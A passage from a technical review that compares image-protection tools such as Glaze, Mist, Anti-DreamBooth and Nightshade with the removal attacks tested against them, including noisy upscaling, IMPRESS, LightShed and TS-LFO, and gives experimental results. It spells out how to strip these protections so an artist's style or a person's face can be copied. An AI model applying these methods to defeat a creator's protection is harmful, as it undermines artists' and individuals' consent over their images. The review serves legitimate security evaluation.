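| Cutout (hides part of each picture) | 14.4% | 12.1% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Mixup | 17.8% | 24.7% | 33.0% | 95.2% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 22.7% | 35.3% | 65.6% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 85.0% | 10.5% | 85.0% |

Adversarial training reached the same accuracy on pictures with the first two protections as on unprotected pictures, so the noise no longer had a measurable effect. Accuracy stayed below 95% because adversarial training itself lowers it. One-Pixel Shortcut resisted adversarial training, probably because it changes its one pixel by far more than 8/255, but it was much weaker against Cutout and Fast AutoAugment. As with face cloaks, an attacker with stored pictures can try each method, including ones developed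 later, and keep the model that does best on a few clean photos.

### Purifying the pictures before training

An attacker can also purify the pictures and then train in the ordinary way. Zhao and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on pictures protected with PhotoGuard or Mist, another protection against generative models. They call these pictures unlearnable samples, though the term here does not refer to the classifier protections described above. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the pictures with DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image generator a particular subject. The test covered 19 kinds of subject at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Precision here is the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigned to the right category.

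| Processing before fine-tuning | PhotoGuard | Mist | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.347 | 0.592 |
| JPEG compression | 0.429 | 0.479 | 0.584 |
| GridPure, a diffusion purifier | 0.547 | 0.542 | 0.618 |
| EditorClean, their own purifier | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.613 |

JPEG compression alone recovered more than half of the precision lost to PhotoGuard. After EditorClean, precision was the same whether or not the original pictures had been protected. FID still differed slightly, at 141.8 for purified PhotoGuard pictures and 132.1 for purified unprotected ones, compared with 200.9 without purification. Precision counts any picture of the right kind of subject, so it doesn't measure how well the generator reproduced a particular dog or toy.

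A second experiment is closer to adversarial poisons. Zhao and colleagues computed ordinary adversarial examples against an ImageNet classifier, with perturbations limited to 4/255, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy rose to 63.2% after the images were purified with DiffPure, another diffusion purifier, and to 65.6% with EditorClean, compared with 78.5% on clean, unprocessed images. Adversarial poisons are the same kind of perturbation, so purification would probably weaken them too. But this experiment used an already trained classifier and did not test training on purified poisons.

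### What the certificate bounds

Because a new training method can undo an experimental result, Wang and colleagues looked for a mathematical upper limit on the attacker's accuracy. They trained a surrogate classifier on the protected pictures, made 1,000 copies of it with random noise added to all the parameters, and measured each copy's accuracy on clean pictures. PUE's patterns had already been optimised against such randomly altered models, so that models close to the surrogate would also do badly.

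The certificate, called (q, η)-learnability, is the smallest accuracy t for which

P[A(θ̂ + e) ≤ t] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Here θ̂ is the surrogate's parameters, e is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every parameter, A is accuracy on the clean test pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the theorem, if the centre of the random draws is within a total distance η of θ̂, a model drawn at random around that centre has an accuracy of at most t with probability at least q.

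For q = 0.9, η = 1.0 and σ = 0.8, the right-hand side is Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or about 0.994. The defender therefore takes roughly the 99.4th percentile of the 1,000 measured accuracies and adds a margin for sampling error. For PUE with ResNet-18, the resulting limit was 13.43% on CIFAR-10 and 1.42% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Both are only slightly better than guessing. The limit applies to the pictures used in the test. A defender who tests on 5,000 pictures has to add about 5 percentage points to extend it to new pictures of the same kind.

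The guarantee covers parameters drawn at random, but an attacker gets parameters by training a model. Wang and colleagues argue that the random draws still cover normally trained models. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on PUE images from different random starting points and found that corresponding parameters differed with a standard deviation of only 0.01, well within the range of the noise.

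That is true of each parameter separately, but ResNet-18 has about 11 million of them. Differences of 0.01 in each add up to a distance of about 33 between two trained models, while random noise of 0.8 in each puts a typical draw about 2,650 from its centre. Trained models lie in a small region that random draws almost never reach, so they could all be accurate without violating the theorem.

### Attackers outside the certificate

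Wang and colleagues' own recovery attack shows how much this matters. They fine-tuned a classifier that had been trained normally on PUE pictures, using a clean 20% of the training set, and its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 72.4%. Most of that gain was possible without moving the parameters by more than 1.0, the same distance as in the certificate. A similar attack on the special surrogate raised its accuracy only from 10.7% to 13.0%, but an attacker has no reason to train a model the way the surrogate was trained.

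Adversarial training is a more serious gap because it needs no clean pictures. It reached 85.0% accuracy on the same protected data, where the certificate gives 13.43%. The theorem still holds because the adversarially trained model isn't a random draw around the surrogate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can defeat PUE and hope that later certificates will cover more of the models it produces.

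For a related reason, the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who purifies the pictures. The surrogate represents models trained on the pictures as published, and training on purified copies can lead to quite different parameters. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the exact perturbation. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the perturbation to authorised users so they can restore the data, but if it leaked, anyone could do the same.

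A different network needs its own certificate because its parameters are different. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and an η of 0.3, the limit was about 13%, close to the limit for ResNet-18. Protection can still work on networks that a certificate doesn't cover. PUE held ResNet-50 to 10.0% and DenseNet-121, another kind of network, to 10.3% when the attacker trained them normally.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, take another approach. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

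average over x of (1 − max_c p(c | x))

where p(c | x) is the probability that picture x belongs to class c. If 80% of the pictures that look a certain way show cats and 20% show dogs, even the best classifier is wrong about 20% of them. The method estimates this error from the labels of similar pictures, then moves cat and dog pictures towards each other to raise it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimate never ends up lower than it started.

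The proof does not cap the attacker's accuracy, because it concerns an estimate of the Bayes error on perturbed pictures, whereas the attacker wants to classify clean ones. The true Bayes error can't rise much either if people can still tell the cats from the dogs, because no classifier, including a person, can have an error below it.

When half of a CIFAR-10 training set was clean, training on that half alone gave 91.2% accuracy. Adding pictures protected by earlier methods raised accuracy to 92.5%, while adding those protected by the new method lowered it to 69.7%. Protected pictures can therefore harm a model even when the attacker also has many clean ones. But an attacker who can identify and discard the protected half gets back to 91.2%.

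Neither guarantee bounds the attacker's compute or time, and no published certificate for unlearnable examples appears to do so. The formula of Wang and colleagues contains a probability, a distance between parameters (η) and a noise level, but no number of training steps or hours. The GPU hours they report are the defender's, about 40 to make the CIFAR-10 perturbations and train the surrogate and one more to certify them. A limit on η does not replace a limit on effort. In the recovery attack, 60 passes through 10,000 small images were enough, a fifth of the training that had produced the classifier.

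## Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against ready-made tools

About 20 works by one artist are enough to fine-tune an image generator to mimic their style, far fewer pictures than it takes to train a classifier. In 2023 researchers released Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, tools that can disrupt this fine-tuning. People downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times in its first three months.

### How the three tools work

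Face cloaks such as Fawkes shift all of a picture's features. Shan and colleagues, who built Glaze, found that this does little to stop an image generator from copying a style. A generator's encoder records objects, positions and colours as well as style, so a cloak that shifts all of them wastes much of the permitted change on features other than style.

Glaze therefore starts by choosing a target style that differs from the artist's own. It measures how far many candidate styles are from the artist's work in the encoder's latent space and picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. An image model then repaints the artwork in the target style, keeping the subject and layout. Finally, Glaze solves

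minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

where x is the artwork, T the target style, Ω(x, T) the repainted version and E the encoder. The original and the repainted version show the same subject, so the perturbation δ mainly has to change the style. The second term penalises visible changes, but only once the LPIPS distance exceeds p, so no single pixel has a fixed limit. A model fine-tuned on the cloaked works should learn a blend of the two styles.

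Mist uses the same kind of encoder attack as PhotoGuard, moving the latent of every artwork towards that of one unrelated image.

Anti-DreamBooth is meant to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, but it also disrupts style mimicry. It works by raising the denoiser's error. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser, so a perturbation computed only against the original model would soon lose its effect. Anti-DreamBooth therefore fine-tunes a surrogate model for a few steps, updates the perturbation against it, and repeats. Some of the effect may still come from the encoder, as Xue and colleagues found for similar protections.

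### What Glaze's developers claimed

Shan and colleagues showed professional artists four imitations beside four originals and asked them to rate how well Glaze had worked. The judges rated it successful for 94.3% of imitations of living artists and 93.3% of imitations of historical ones. Without Glaze, these figures were below 5%. When the artist had cloaked only a quarter of their works, the figure was still 87.2%.

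The rating stayed above 85% when Shan and colleagues tried to defeat the cloak with noise, compression, denoising and upscaling, and above 88% against the training method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used to defeat face cloaks. Shan and colleagues explain that a weakened face cloak usually fails completely, because the system identifies the right person, whereas a weakened style cloak still changes the generated picture.

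These tests had two limits that became important later. The judges counted the protection as successful if the imitation was merely ugly. The denoiser and upscaler ran only on the finished imitations, after the model had learned from noisy or compressed pictures.

The first public claim of a bypass came soon after Glaze's release, in Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking*. Spawning, which runs a competing scheme for opting out of AI training, said the bypass took less than an hour. The evidence is weak because Spawning tested only eight works, all by Salvador Dalí, and judged the results itself. It thought even the imitations of cloaked works looked like Dalí. According to Glaze's website, the tool has little or no effect on styles the base model already knows, which probably include Dalí's.

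### The dispute over IMPRESS

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, made a more systematic attempt. Their method exploits a side effect of attacking the encoder. If a model encodes an ordinary painting and decodes it again, the result looks almost the same as the painting. A cloaked painting comes back visibly changed because its latent describes another style. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the cloaked one but survives this round trip:

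minimise ‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x′, x_c) − p, 0)

where x_c is the cloaked picture, x′ the purified one and D the decoder. The attacker doesn't need the original or the target style.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on works by historical artists and used CLIP to classify the genre of each imitation. The correct genre was among CLIP's top three predictions for 90.8% of imitations when the training pictures were unprotected, 42.5% when they were cloaked and 87.0% when they were cloaked and then purified. For the cloaking, the team had to write its own version of Glaze from the published description.

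They also tried to strengthen Glaze by adding the round-trip error to its optimisation, so that a cloaked picture would come back unchanged. IMPRESS still raised the score to between 82% and 86%. When they gave the new term the most weight, the cloak stopped working, and the score was 77% even without purification. The two aims probably conflict, since a latent that describes another style will not easily decode into the original painting.

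Glaze's developers ran the IMPRESS code themselves and replied in December 2023 with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They objected that Cao and colleagues had tested famous painters whose styles the model had already learned. When they tried two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many flaws. Purification also worked poorly on smooth painting styles, and it blurred uncloaked pictures.

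Glaze's developers also criticised the CLIP score, because CLIP still recognises a very bad cubist painting as cubist. That is a fair criticism, but their own paper had used the same kind of score alongside artists' ratings. Their reply relied on a few sample pictures, so neither side had shown how people would judge purified imitations of a range of artists.

### Adding noise and then upscaling

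Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, set out to settle this. They tested all three tools against four removal methods:

- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the protected pictures before fine-tuning.
- DiffPure adds noise and then has a diffusion model remove it.
- Noisy upscaling adds noise and then enlarges the picture with an AI upscaler.
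- IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS with added noise, steers the generator away from the cloak's visible traces and cleans up the finished imitations.

The first three only process the pictures, so an attacker can use them even with a company's closed model, as long as the company offers fine-tuning.

Noisy upscaling, which adds noise to a picture and then upscales it, worked best, although neither step is enough alone. Noise hides the perturbation without removing it, and a model fine-tuned on noisy pictures learns to produce noisy pictures. An upscaler adds plausible detail as it enlarges a picture, but on its own it largely preserves the perturbation. Compressing the picture before upscaling doesn't help much, because the upscaler magnifies the compression marks.

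The combination works because the upscaler's developers trained it on noisy pictures, so it has learned to remove noise. The attacker gives it

x + δ + n

where n is random noise, typically larger than the perturbation δ. Like other models that the perturbation does not disturb, the upscaler redraws the picture from what it has learned about ordinary pictures, so it removes n and δ together.

Noisy upscaling doesn't depend on how the defender computed the perturbation, and it doesn't require the attacker to identify the hidden "dimension" in which Glaze's cloak works. Glaze's website tells artists that this dimension differs for each picture and that an attacker will struggle without identifying it.

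### The comparison with unprotected art

Hönig and colleagues chose five historical artists and five living ones whose styles the base model could not already imitate. For each artist, they protected 18 pictures, applied one of the removal methods or none, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an ordinary public script. They gave every fine-tuned model the same ten prompts. They assumed the attacker had no unprotected works, which favours the defender.

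For each prompt, annotators compared the result with a picture from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected works. Five people judged each pair, saying which picture had the higher quality and, separately, which better matched the artist's style. The success rate for an artist is

votes for the imitation of protected art ÷ (10 prompts × 5 annotators)

A rate of 50% means that people can't tell imitations of protected art from imitations of unprotected art. A rate near 0% means that protection almost always makes the imitation worse. The rate doesn't measure whether the imitation is good. In a separate check, annotators judged just over 70% of the imitations of unprotected art successful, so even an attacker who reaches 50% will sometimes get a poor likeness.

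The annotators were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. This could have biased the study in the attacker's favour, since guessing pushes the rate towards 50%. In a pilot, the answers were barely better than chance. The team then added training and accepted only workers who got at least 80% of the control questions right. The final annotators were clearly not just guessing, because they strongly preferred the unprotected version when nobody had tried to remove Mist or Anti-DreamBooth.

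The table gives average success rates for quality, followed by style.

| Removal method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% / 21.8% | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% |
| Gaussian noising | 20.6% / 31.2% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2% / 28.6% | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% |
| DiffPure | 26.6% / 31.0% | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0% / 44.0% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% |
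| Best of the four | 56.6% / 52.4% | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against every tool, averaged across quality and style. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%), so the Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to it. Even in comparisons where every rater judged against it, the imitations often showed no marks from the cloak, and the model had often failed to capture the style from unprotected works too.

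The best-of-four rates are harder to interpret. For each prompt, Hönig and colleagues kept whichever of the four results the annotators liked best, then compared it with a single imitation of unprotected art. Having four attempts against one would raise the rate even if every method were mediocre, and using the same votes to pick the best result and to score it also favors lucky results. Rates above 50% therefore don't mean that protected works are better training material. But a real attacker can also make several attempts and keep the best, so the advantage is realistic.

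### Glaze without any removal

Glaze was the weakest of the three tools when the attacker did nothing to remove it. Hönig and colleagues put mimicry's success rate against it at 30%, close to the average for style and above the average for quality. They calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. In that evaluation, mimicry failed for about 4% of unprotected works and succeeded for about 6% of cloaked ones, and a judge would prefer the cloaked imitation only in one of those two cases.

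The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning. The script that Glaze's developers shared used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper reported using version 2.1, and it produced much worse imitations even of unprotected art. Both versions have the same encoder, so the cloak should have disturbed the latents equally, but its effect on the imitations depended on how the attacker trained the model.

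Protection also varied greatly between artists. With no attempt to remove the protection, the success rate for quality against Glaze was 2% for Albrecht Dürer and 42% for Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, a Russian printmaker. After noisy upscaling, it ranged from 12% for one of the living artists to 56% for Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. The model imitated that living artist badly even from unprotected works, so the 12% may owe little to Glaze. Each figure rests on only 50 votes, so a difference of several points could be chance, but the gaps between the extremes are too wide for that. None of the tools gave artists an estimate of how well it would work for them.

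Hönig and colleagues conclude that noisy upscaling could have defeated the tools from the day of their release, because it uses only techniques that already existed. The protection lifetime was therefore zero against an attacker who thought of combining those techniques. An attacker who relied on published methods would have had to wait until the paper appeared in June 2024, 15 months after Glaze's release, or use the less reliable IMPRESS in the meantime.

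### The Glaze team's reply and version 2.1

Glaze 2.0 and a second version of Mist came out after the user study. Hönig and colleagues tried both on works by one living artist, Stas Voloshin, who paints in a cartoon style. The new perturbations were easier to see, and noisy upscaling still removed them. Hönig and colleagues judged these results by eye, without annotators.

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but argued that it also harms the art. The attack adds noise to a picture, and a diffusion model then replaces many of the artist's own pixels with guesses. Removing more of the cloak therefore also removes more of the style the attacker wants to copy. They think faces, high-contrast pictures and textured art are damaged most, while smooth styles with flat colours are more vulnerable to the attack.

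Hönig and colleagues had partly tested this by applying noisy upscaling to unprotected originals by six of the artists. Annotators preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style, so they saw almost no damage. But the test covered only two works per artist, and a professional might notice losses that these annotators missed.

The results for individual artists are also inconclusive. After noisy upscaling of Glaze-protected pictures, the success rate for quality was 26% for Dürer, known for finely detailed prints, and 56% for Hopper, who painted broad, smooth areas. That fits the team's argument. With Mist, however, the rate was 38% for both artists, although the upscaler should have damaged Dürer's detail just as much.

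The team had reported the opposite for IMPRESS, which struggled most with smooth styles in their tests. If both findings hold, an attacker can choose whichever method works better on the artist's style.

The Glaze team responded to the attack with version 2.1, which they described as a short-term adjustment. They first tested it against their own copy of noisy upscaling. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added results from it and acknowledged that the shared code produced better pictures than the team's copy. They maintained that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, though it works less well on smooth art and on styles the base model can already reproduce, such as anime. Their evidence is sample pictures, without ratings or success rates.

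Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 protects against the attacks in their paper. They object that it can't protect works already published with an older cloak, and that someone may adapt the attacks to the new version. The two teams also disagree about whether a protection that will eventually fail is worth offering.

### Later tests

In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) independently tested Glaze 2.1 with a different attack. They assumed that the attacker has a few unprotected works by the artist, such as older uploads or photos taken in a gallery. The attacker runs these through the public tool to get pairs of uncloaked and cloaked pictures, then trains a model to turn the cloaked versions back into the uncloaked ones. The model can then clean cloaked works for which the attacker has no original.

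Wang and colleagues cloaked 20 of Voloshin's paintings with Glaze 2.1. A model fine-tuned on them produced pictures full of irregular patterns, so the new version disrupted ordinary fine-tuning. They trained their remover on only 5 or 10 pairs from other paintings by Voloshin, and after purification the patterns no longer appeared in the imitations. Wang and colleagues also report that their remover preserves fine detail better than noisy upscaling does, which gives some support to the Glaze team's complaint. The evidence is again a set of sample pictures, this time for a single artist.

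A remover can learn from so few examples only if cloaks on different pictures resemble each other. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later research that found such recurring patterns in Glaze. This finding partly contradicts the website's claim that the hidden dimension changes with every picture.

Outside researchers have had difficulty testing Glaze because its developers keep the code closed, which they say makes tailored attacks harder. *CopyrightMeter* (2024), a comparison of copyright protections, used a reimplementation instead of version 2.1. The two produced similar-looking cloaks, but the reimplementation protected slightly less, so the paper's results may understate how well Glaze works. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents another trained remover, reports that Glaze could not be run from a command line and that the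 Glaze team did not answer a request for a suitable version or a ready-made set of cloaked pictures. Closed code therefore slows down researchers as well as attackers, though it didn't stop Wang and colleagues, who needed only the finished program.

Noisy upscaling still works against newer protections. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six protections on 300 artworks in November 2026, including PhotoGuard and StyleGuard (2025) but not Glaze. The attacker fine-tuned a model on one protected work at a time. A work passed if its protection reached a level at which people judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use.

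With perturbations limited to 18/255, more than twice the limit Hönig and colleagues had used for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, only about half of the works passed after noisy upscaling. The pass rates on three automated scores were 54%, 47% and 55%, each for the single protection that did best on that score. Even for works that passed, many of the imitations would still have been usable.

Kang and colleagues also confirmed that protection varies between works. Under the same protection and limit, results differed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs. Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. This made it possible to predict the outcome from a short trial before publishing.

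On one of the style scores, their predictor classified 48% of the works as likely to fail after noisy upscaling whichever protection the artist chose. At the highest limit, 33% of those works passed, compared with 74% of the rest. An artist could use these predictions to decide which works to keep offline, though they cover only removal methods that the predictor's developers have already tested.

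## Nightshade and Glaze against LightShed, a purpose-built remover

Noisy upscaling requires no knowledge of how the defender made the perturbation. LightShed, which researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented in August 2025, instead learns what the output of particular tools looks like. Its main target was Nightshade, a second tool from the Glaze team. Glaze and Nightshade had almost nine million downloads between them by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

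### How Nightshade poisons a concept

Glaze is meant to disrupt fine-tuning, while Nightshade is aimed at companies that train base models on huge collections of scraped pictures. Nightshade is designed to corrupt what the model learns about a concept, so that a request for a dog, for example, produces something like a cat.

To poison a picture of a dog, the tool generates a picture of a cat and solves

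minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_a)‖², while keeping the visible change small

where x is the dog picture, x_a the generated cat and E an encoder. This is the same kind of encoder attack that PhotoGuard and Mist use. People and ordinary classifiers still see a dog, so the picture matches its caption, but the model trains on a latent that resembles a cat's. After enough such examples, it associates the word "dog" with the features of cats. The damage can spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

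Earlier poisoning attacks typically had to control almost 20% of the training data, which is unrealistic for a collection of billions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that only a small part of such a collection shows any one concept, so an attack on that concept has far fewer clean pictures to outweigh. They reported that about 50 to 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a concept in SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, while an attack that only gave pictures the wrong captions needed 500 to 1,000. About 250 Nightshade attacks on different concepts damaged the model's output in general.

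Only pictures that enter training count towards these numbers. Nightshade can't affect a model that a company has already trained, and it does no damage if the company finds the poisoned pictures and leaves them out. The developers expected companies to try this. Shawn Shan, one of them, told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* that they designed the poison to make bad data very hard to separate from good.

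### Learning the perturbation from the tool

An attacker who finds a protected picture online can't calculate its perturbation, because they don't have the original. But they can download Nightshade, run it on any clean pictures they like and subtract each original from its protected version:

δ = T(x) − x

where T is the tool. Each pair gives the exact perturbation, so the attacker can make as many training examples as they want, with the correct answer attached. The same approach had defeated face cloaks in 2021. The pictures don't have to come from the artist the attacker wants to copy, whereas BridgePure needed a few of that artist's unprotected works.

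Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used such examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders reproduce the picture they receive. LightShed's discards the content of the picture and reproduces only the perturbation. For a new picture x, it calculates

δ̂ = R(x)

H(δ̂) = −Σ p_k log p_k

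x_clean = x − δ̂

Here R is the autoencoder and δ̂ is its estimate of the perturbation. H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the values in the estimate are, and p_k is the share of those values equal to k. If the picture is unprotected, the estimate should be almost blank, with an entropy near zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed classifies the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate from it.

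The researchers describe the three stages as detection, reverse engineering and removal, but for each new picture LightShed estimates the perturbation first, because it needs that estimate to detect the protection. If the estimate is accurate, subtracting it leaves the artist's own brushwork intact, whereas noisy upscaling redraws the whole picture. Any error in the estimate stays in the picture as a new disturbance.

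### Filtering a large collection

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, missing one in 5,000, and raised no false alarms on clean ones. If it did as well on a real collection, artists would have to publish about 250,000 poisoned pictures of one concept for 50 to enter training. The absence of false alarms also matters because most scraped pictures are unprotected. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, a company would lose ten million pictures out of every billion.

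Nightshade's developers were wrong to expect that companies would struggle to tell protected pictures from clean ones, at least when a company trains a detector for the purpose. An artist may still benefit if the company discards every picture that LightShed flags, because the company then doesn't train on the artist's work, which may be all the artist wanted. But the artist can no longer punish companies that scrape without permission. Someone who wants to imitate a particular artist needs that artist's pictures, so they have to remove the protection instead of discarding the pictures.

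The University of Cambridge gives a percentage for detection, but on removal it says only that LightShed "effectively removed" Nightshade's perturbations. Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated LightShed against Glaze and other tools. A detection rate doesn't measure how good imitations made from the cleaned images would be, because detecting a perturbation requires finding only traces of it, while removing it requires reproducing it closely. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* reports a user study in which ordinary image models removed Mist's protection better than LightShed did.

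Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalises across protection methods, so one trained model can recognise the output of several tools. For Glaze and Nightshade, this may be partly because they share components. According to Nightshade's user guide, the program uses the same models as Glaze and looks for copies that Glaze has already installed.

### Why the perturbations are recognisable

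An autoencoder can't estimate a perturbation that is unrelated to the picture and different every time. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a December 2025 study from the University of California, Davis, investigated why Glaze and Nightshade perturbations are more predictable.

The researchers used Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Narrow waves represent fine detail and broad waves gradual shading, and each wave has a direction. In a drawing of a cube, a few directions dominate because of the straight edges and even shading. Glaze and Nightshade mostly changed the waves that were already strong, whereas random noise would add about the same amount in every direction. Glaze strengthened waves of all widths fairly evenly, while Nightshade had more effect on the broadest and narrowest ones.

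Someone who knows the picture can therefore predict part of the perturbation, and the protected version shows almost the same picture as the original. The perturbation is probably partly predictable because the tools calculate every change from an encoder's response to the picture, though the study did not test that explanation.

The study also examined LightShed's response to nine pictures, each in four versions: unprotected, protected with Glaze, protected with Nightshade, and protected with both. The protected versions caused the strongest responses in the network's second and third layers, mostly in the same few channels regardless of what the picture showed. Deeper layers hardly responded. LightShed therefore seems to respond to a recurring texture rather than to the picture's subject.

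Another of the study's tests is less convincing. The researchers blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time, measured how much the result differed from the protected version, and concluded that the perturbations follow the picture's shapes and lighting. But inside a black square, the difference is the brightness of the protected picture, so this test would give similar maps for almost any faint perturbation.

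In another experiment, the researchers added six kinds of noise to a clean picture, using six masks and eight strengths, and ran the resulting 288 pictures through LightShed.

| Noise | Share that LightShed detected |
|---|---|
| Random | 77.1% |
| Random, enlarged to twice the grain size | 41.7% |
| Random, enlarged to four times the grain size | 0% |
| From Glaze | 50.0% |
| From Nightshade | 93.8% |
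| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |

The study describes the last three rates as results for protected artworks, but its totals add up only if they refer to masked noise as well, with 48 pictures of each kind. The rates suggest that Glaze is harder to detect than Nightshade and that using both makes detection easier, but they don't mean that LightShed misses half of all Glaze-protected art. One artist told Scientific American that she runs every work through Nightshade and then Glaze, as Ben Zhao of the Glaze team recommends. That may give better protection against attackers who don't look for perturbations, but it could make her work easier to detect.

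The results for random noise suggest two weaknesses in LightShed. It flagged most pictures with ordinary random noise, so it might also flag grainy photos that nobody has protected. It also never detected the coarsest noise, probably because its training examples contained nothing similar. A protection tool that produced unfamiliar perturbations might therefore escape detection until the attacker trained LightShed on that tool's output. Coarse noise alone would give little protection, because it does little to disrupt an image generator.

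### Repairing the latent

Some removers don't need examples from the protection tool. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called TS-LFO. It assumes the attacker has full access to a latent diffusion model, which is easy to get when the model's weights are open, but doesn't know which protection the defender used.

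TS-LFO exploits the same weakness that IMPRESS does, the mismatch between a protected picture and its decoded latent. Xu and colleagues found that the LPIPS distance between a face photo and its decoded version was 0.032 without protection and 0.119 with AdvDM. The distorted latents also made fine-tuning harder. Anti-DreamBooth, for example, raised the denoiser's training error by 25%.

IMPRESS searches for a better picture, whereas TS-LFO starts by adjusting the latent. Its first stage solves

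minimise over z: ‖D(z) − x_p‖² + λ · ‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε‖²

where x_p is the protected picture, z its latent and D the decoder. The first term makes the latent describe the picture again. For the second, the attacker adds random noise ε to the latent, which gives z_t, and measures how badly the denoiser ε_θ predicts that noise. The weight λ changes with the noise level t. Minimising both terms produces a latent that matches the picture and is easy for the model to learn from.

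This can blur the picture, so in the second stage TS-LFO decodes the latent, limits how far each pixel can differ from the protected picture, and encodes the result again. A little of the perturbation may remain, but according to Xu and colleagues it hardly affects training.

The test of TS-LFO used photos of 50 people, five per person, with perturbations limited to 16/255. For each person, Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned with DreamBooth and used to generate 50 pictures. The table shows FID and a face-recognition score, which measures how closely the generated faces match the real person. A lower FID and a higher face-recognition score are better for the attacker.

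| Protection | FID, no removal | FID, random noise | FID, TS-LFO | Face match, no removal | Face match, TS-LFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 364.3 | 186.6 | 167.7 | 0.256 | 0.452 |
| SimAC | 306.8 | 182.5 | 170.2 | 0.284 | 0.450 |
| AdvDM | 237.0 | 206.6 | 181.3 | 0.246 | 0.369 |
| PhotoGuard | 210.5 | 178.0 | 171.7 | 0.316 | 0.449 |
| DisDiff | 175.0 | 176.6 | 165.9 | 0.427 | 0.467 |
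| None | 172.4 | not tested | 169.4 | 0.465 | 0.480 |

TS-LFO almost eliminated the effect of four of the protections, though DisDiff had done little on these photos to begin with. AdvDM held up best, and the faces generated from its photos still matched the real people less closely than those from unprotected photos. TS-LFO also improved the FID score for unprotected photos, from 172.4 to 169.4, so 169.4 is the fairer baseline for protected photos after TS-LFO. Some of their scores are better than 172.4, but this doesn't mean that protection helped the attacker.

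Adding random noise to the photos reversed more than 90% of the rise in FID that Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC had caused, but it did less well with human judges. Xu and colleagues asked 100 users to choose the two to four best pictures from a set that covered five removal methods and no removal. For Anti-DreamBooth, 72% chose the TS-LFO picture, 49% the one made after adding noise, and 9% the one made without any removal. The set didn't include a picture generated from unprotected photos, so the survey compares the removal methods but doesn't show that any of them restored full quality.

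The results also depend on how the attacker trains the model. With Textual Inversion, which teaches a model a new word for the subject without changing its parameters, TS-LFO undid less than half of the FID damage from AdvDM on faces.

Xu and colleagues did not test TS-LFO on Glaze or Nightshade, but it might work on them too, because both tools distort latents. TS-LFO takes six minutes to process a small image (512 × 512 pixels) and has to start again for each new one, whereas LightShed does most of its computation once, during training.

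### Secret randomness and closed code

Glaze chooses its target styles partly at random, but an attacker can still train a remover by running the public program on thousands of images. The remover can then learn what the perturbations have in common across the different styles.

Giving each user a secret key, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested for face cloaks, would help only if different keys produced perturbations that looked very different. The tool's designers have limited freedom to vary the perturbations because every version still has to disrupt the encoder. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* recommends less predictable perturbations, spread more evenly over wave widths and directions, but the study did not build any or test whether they would protect a picture.

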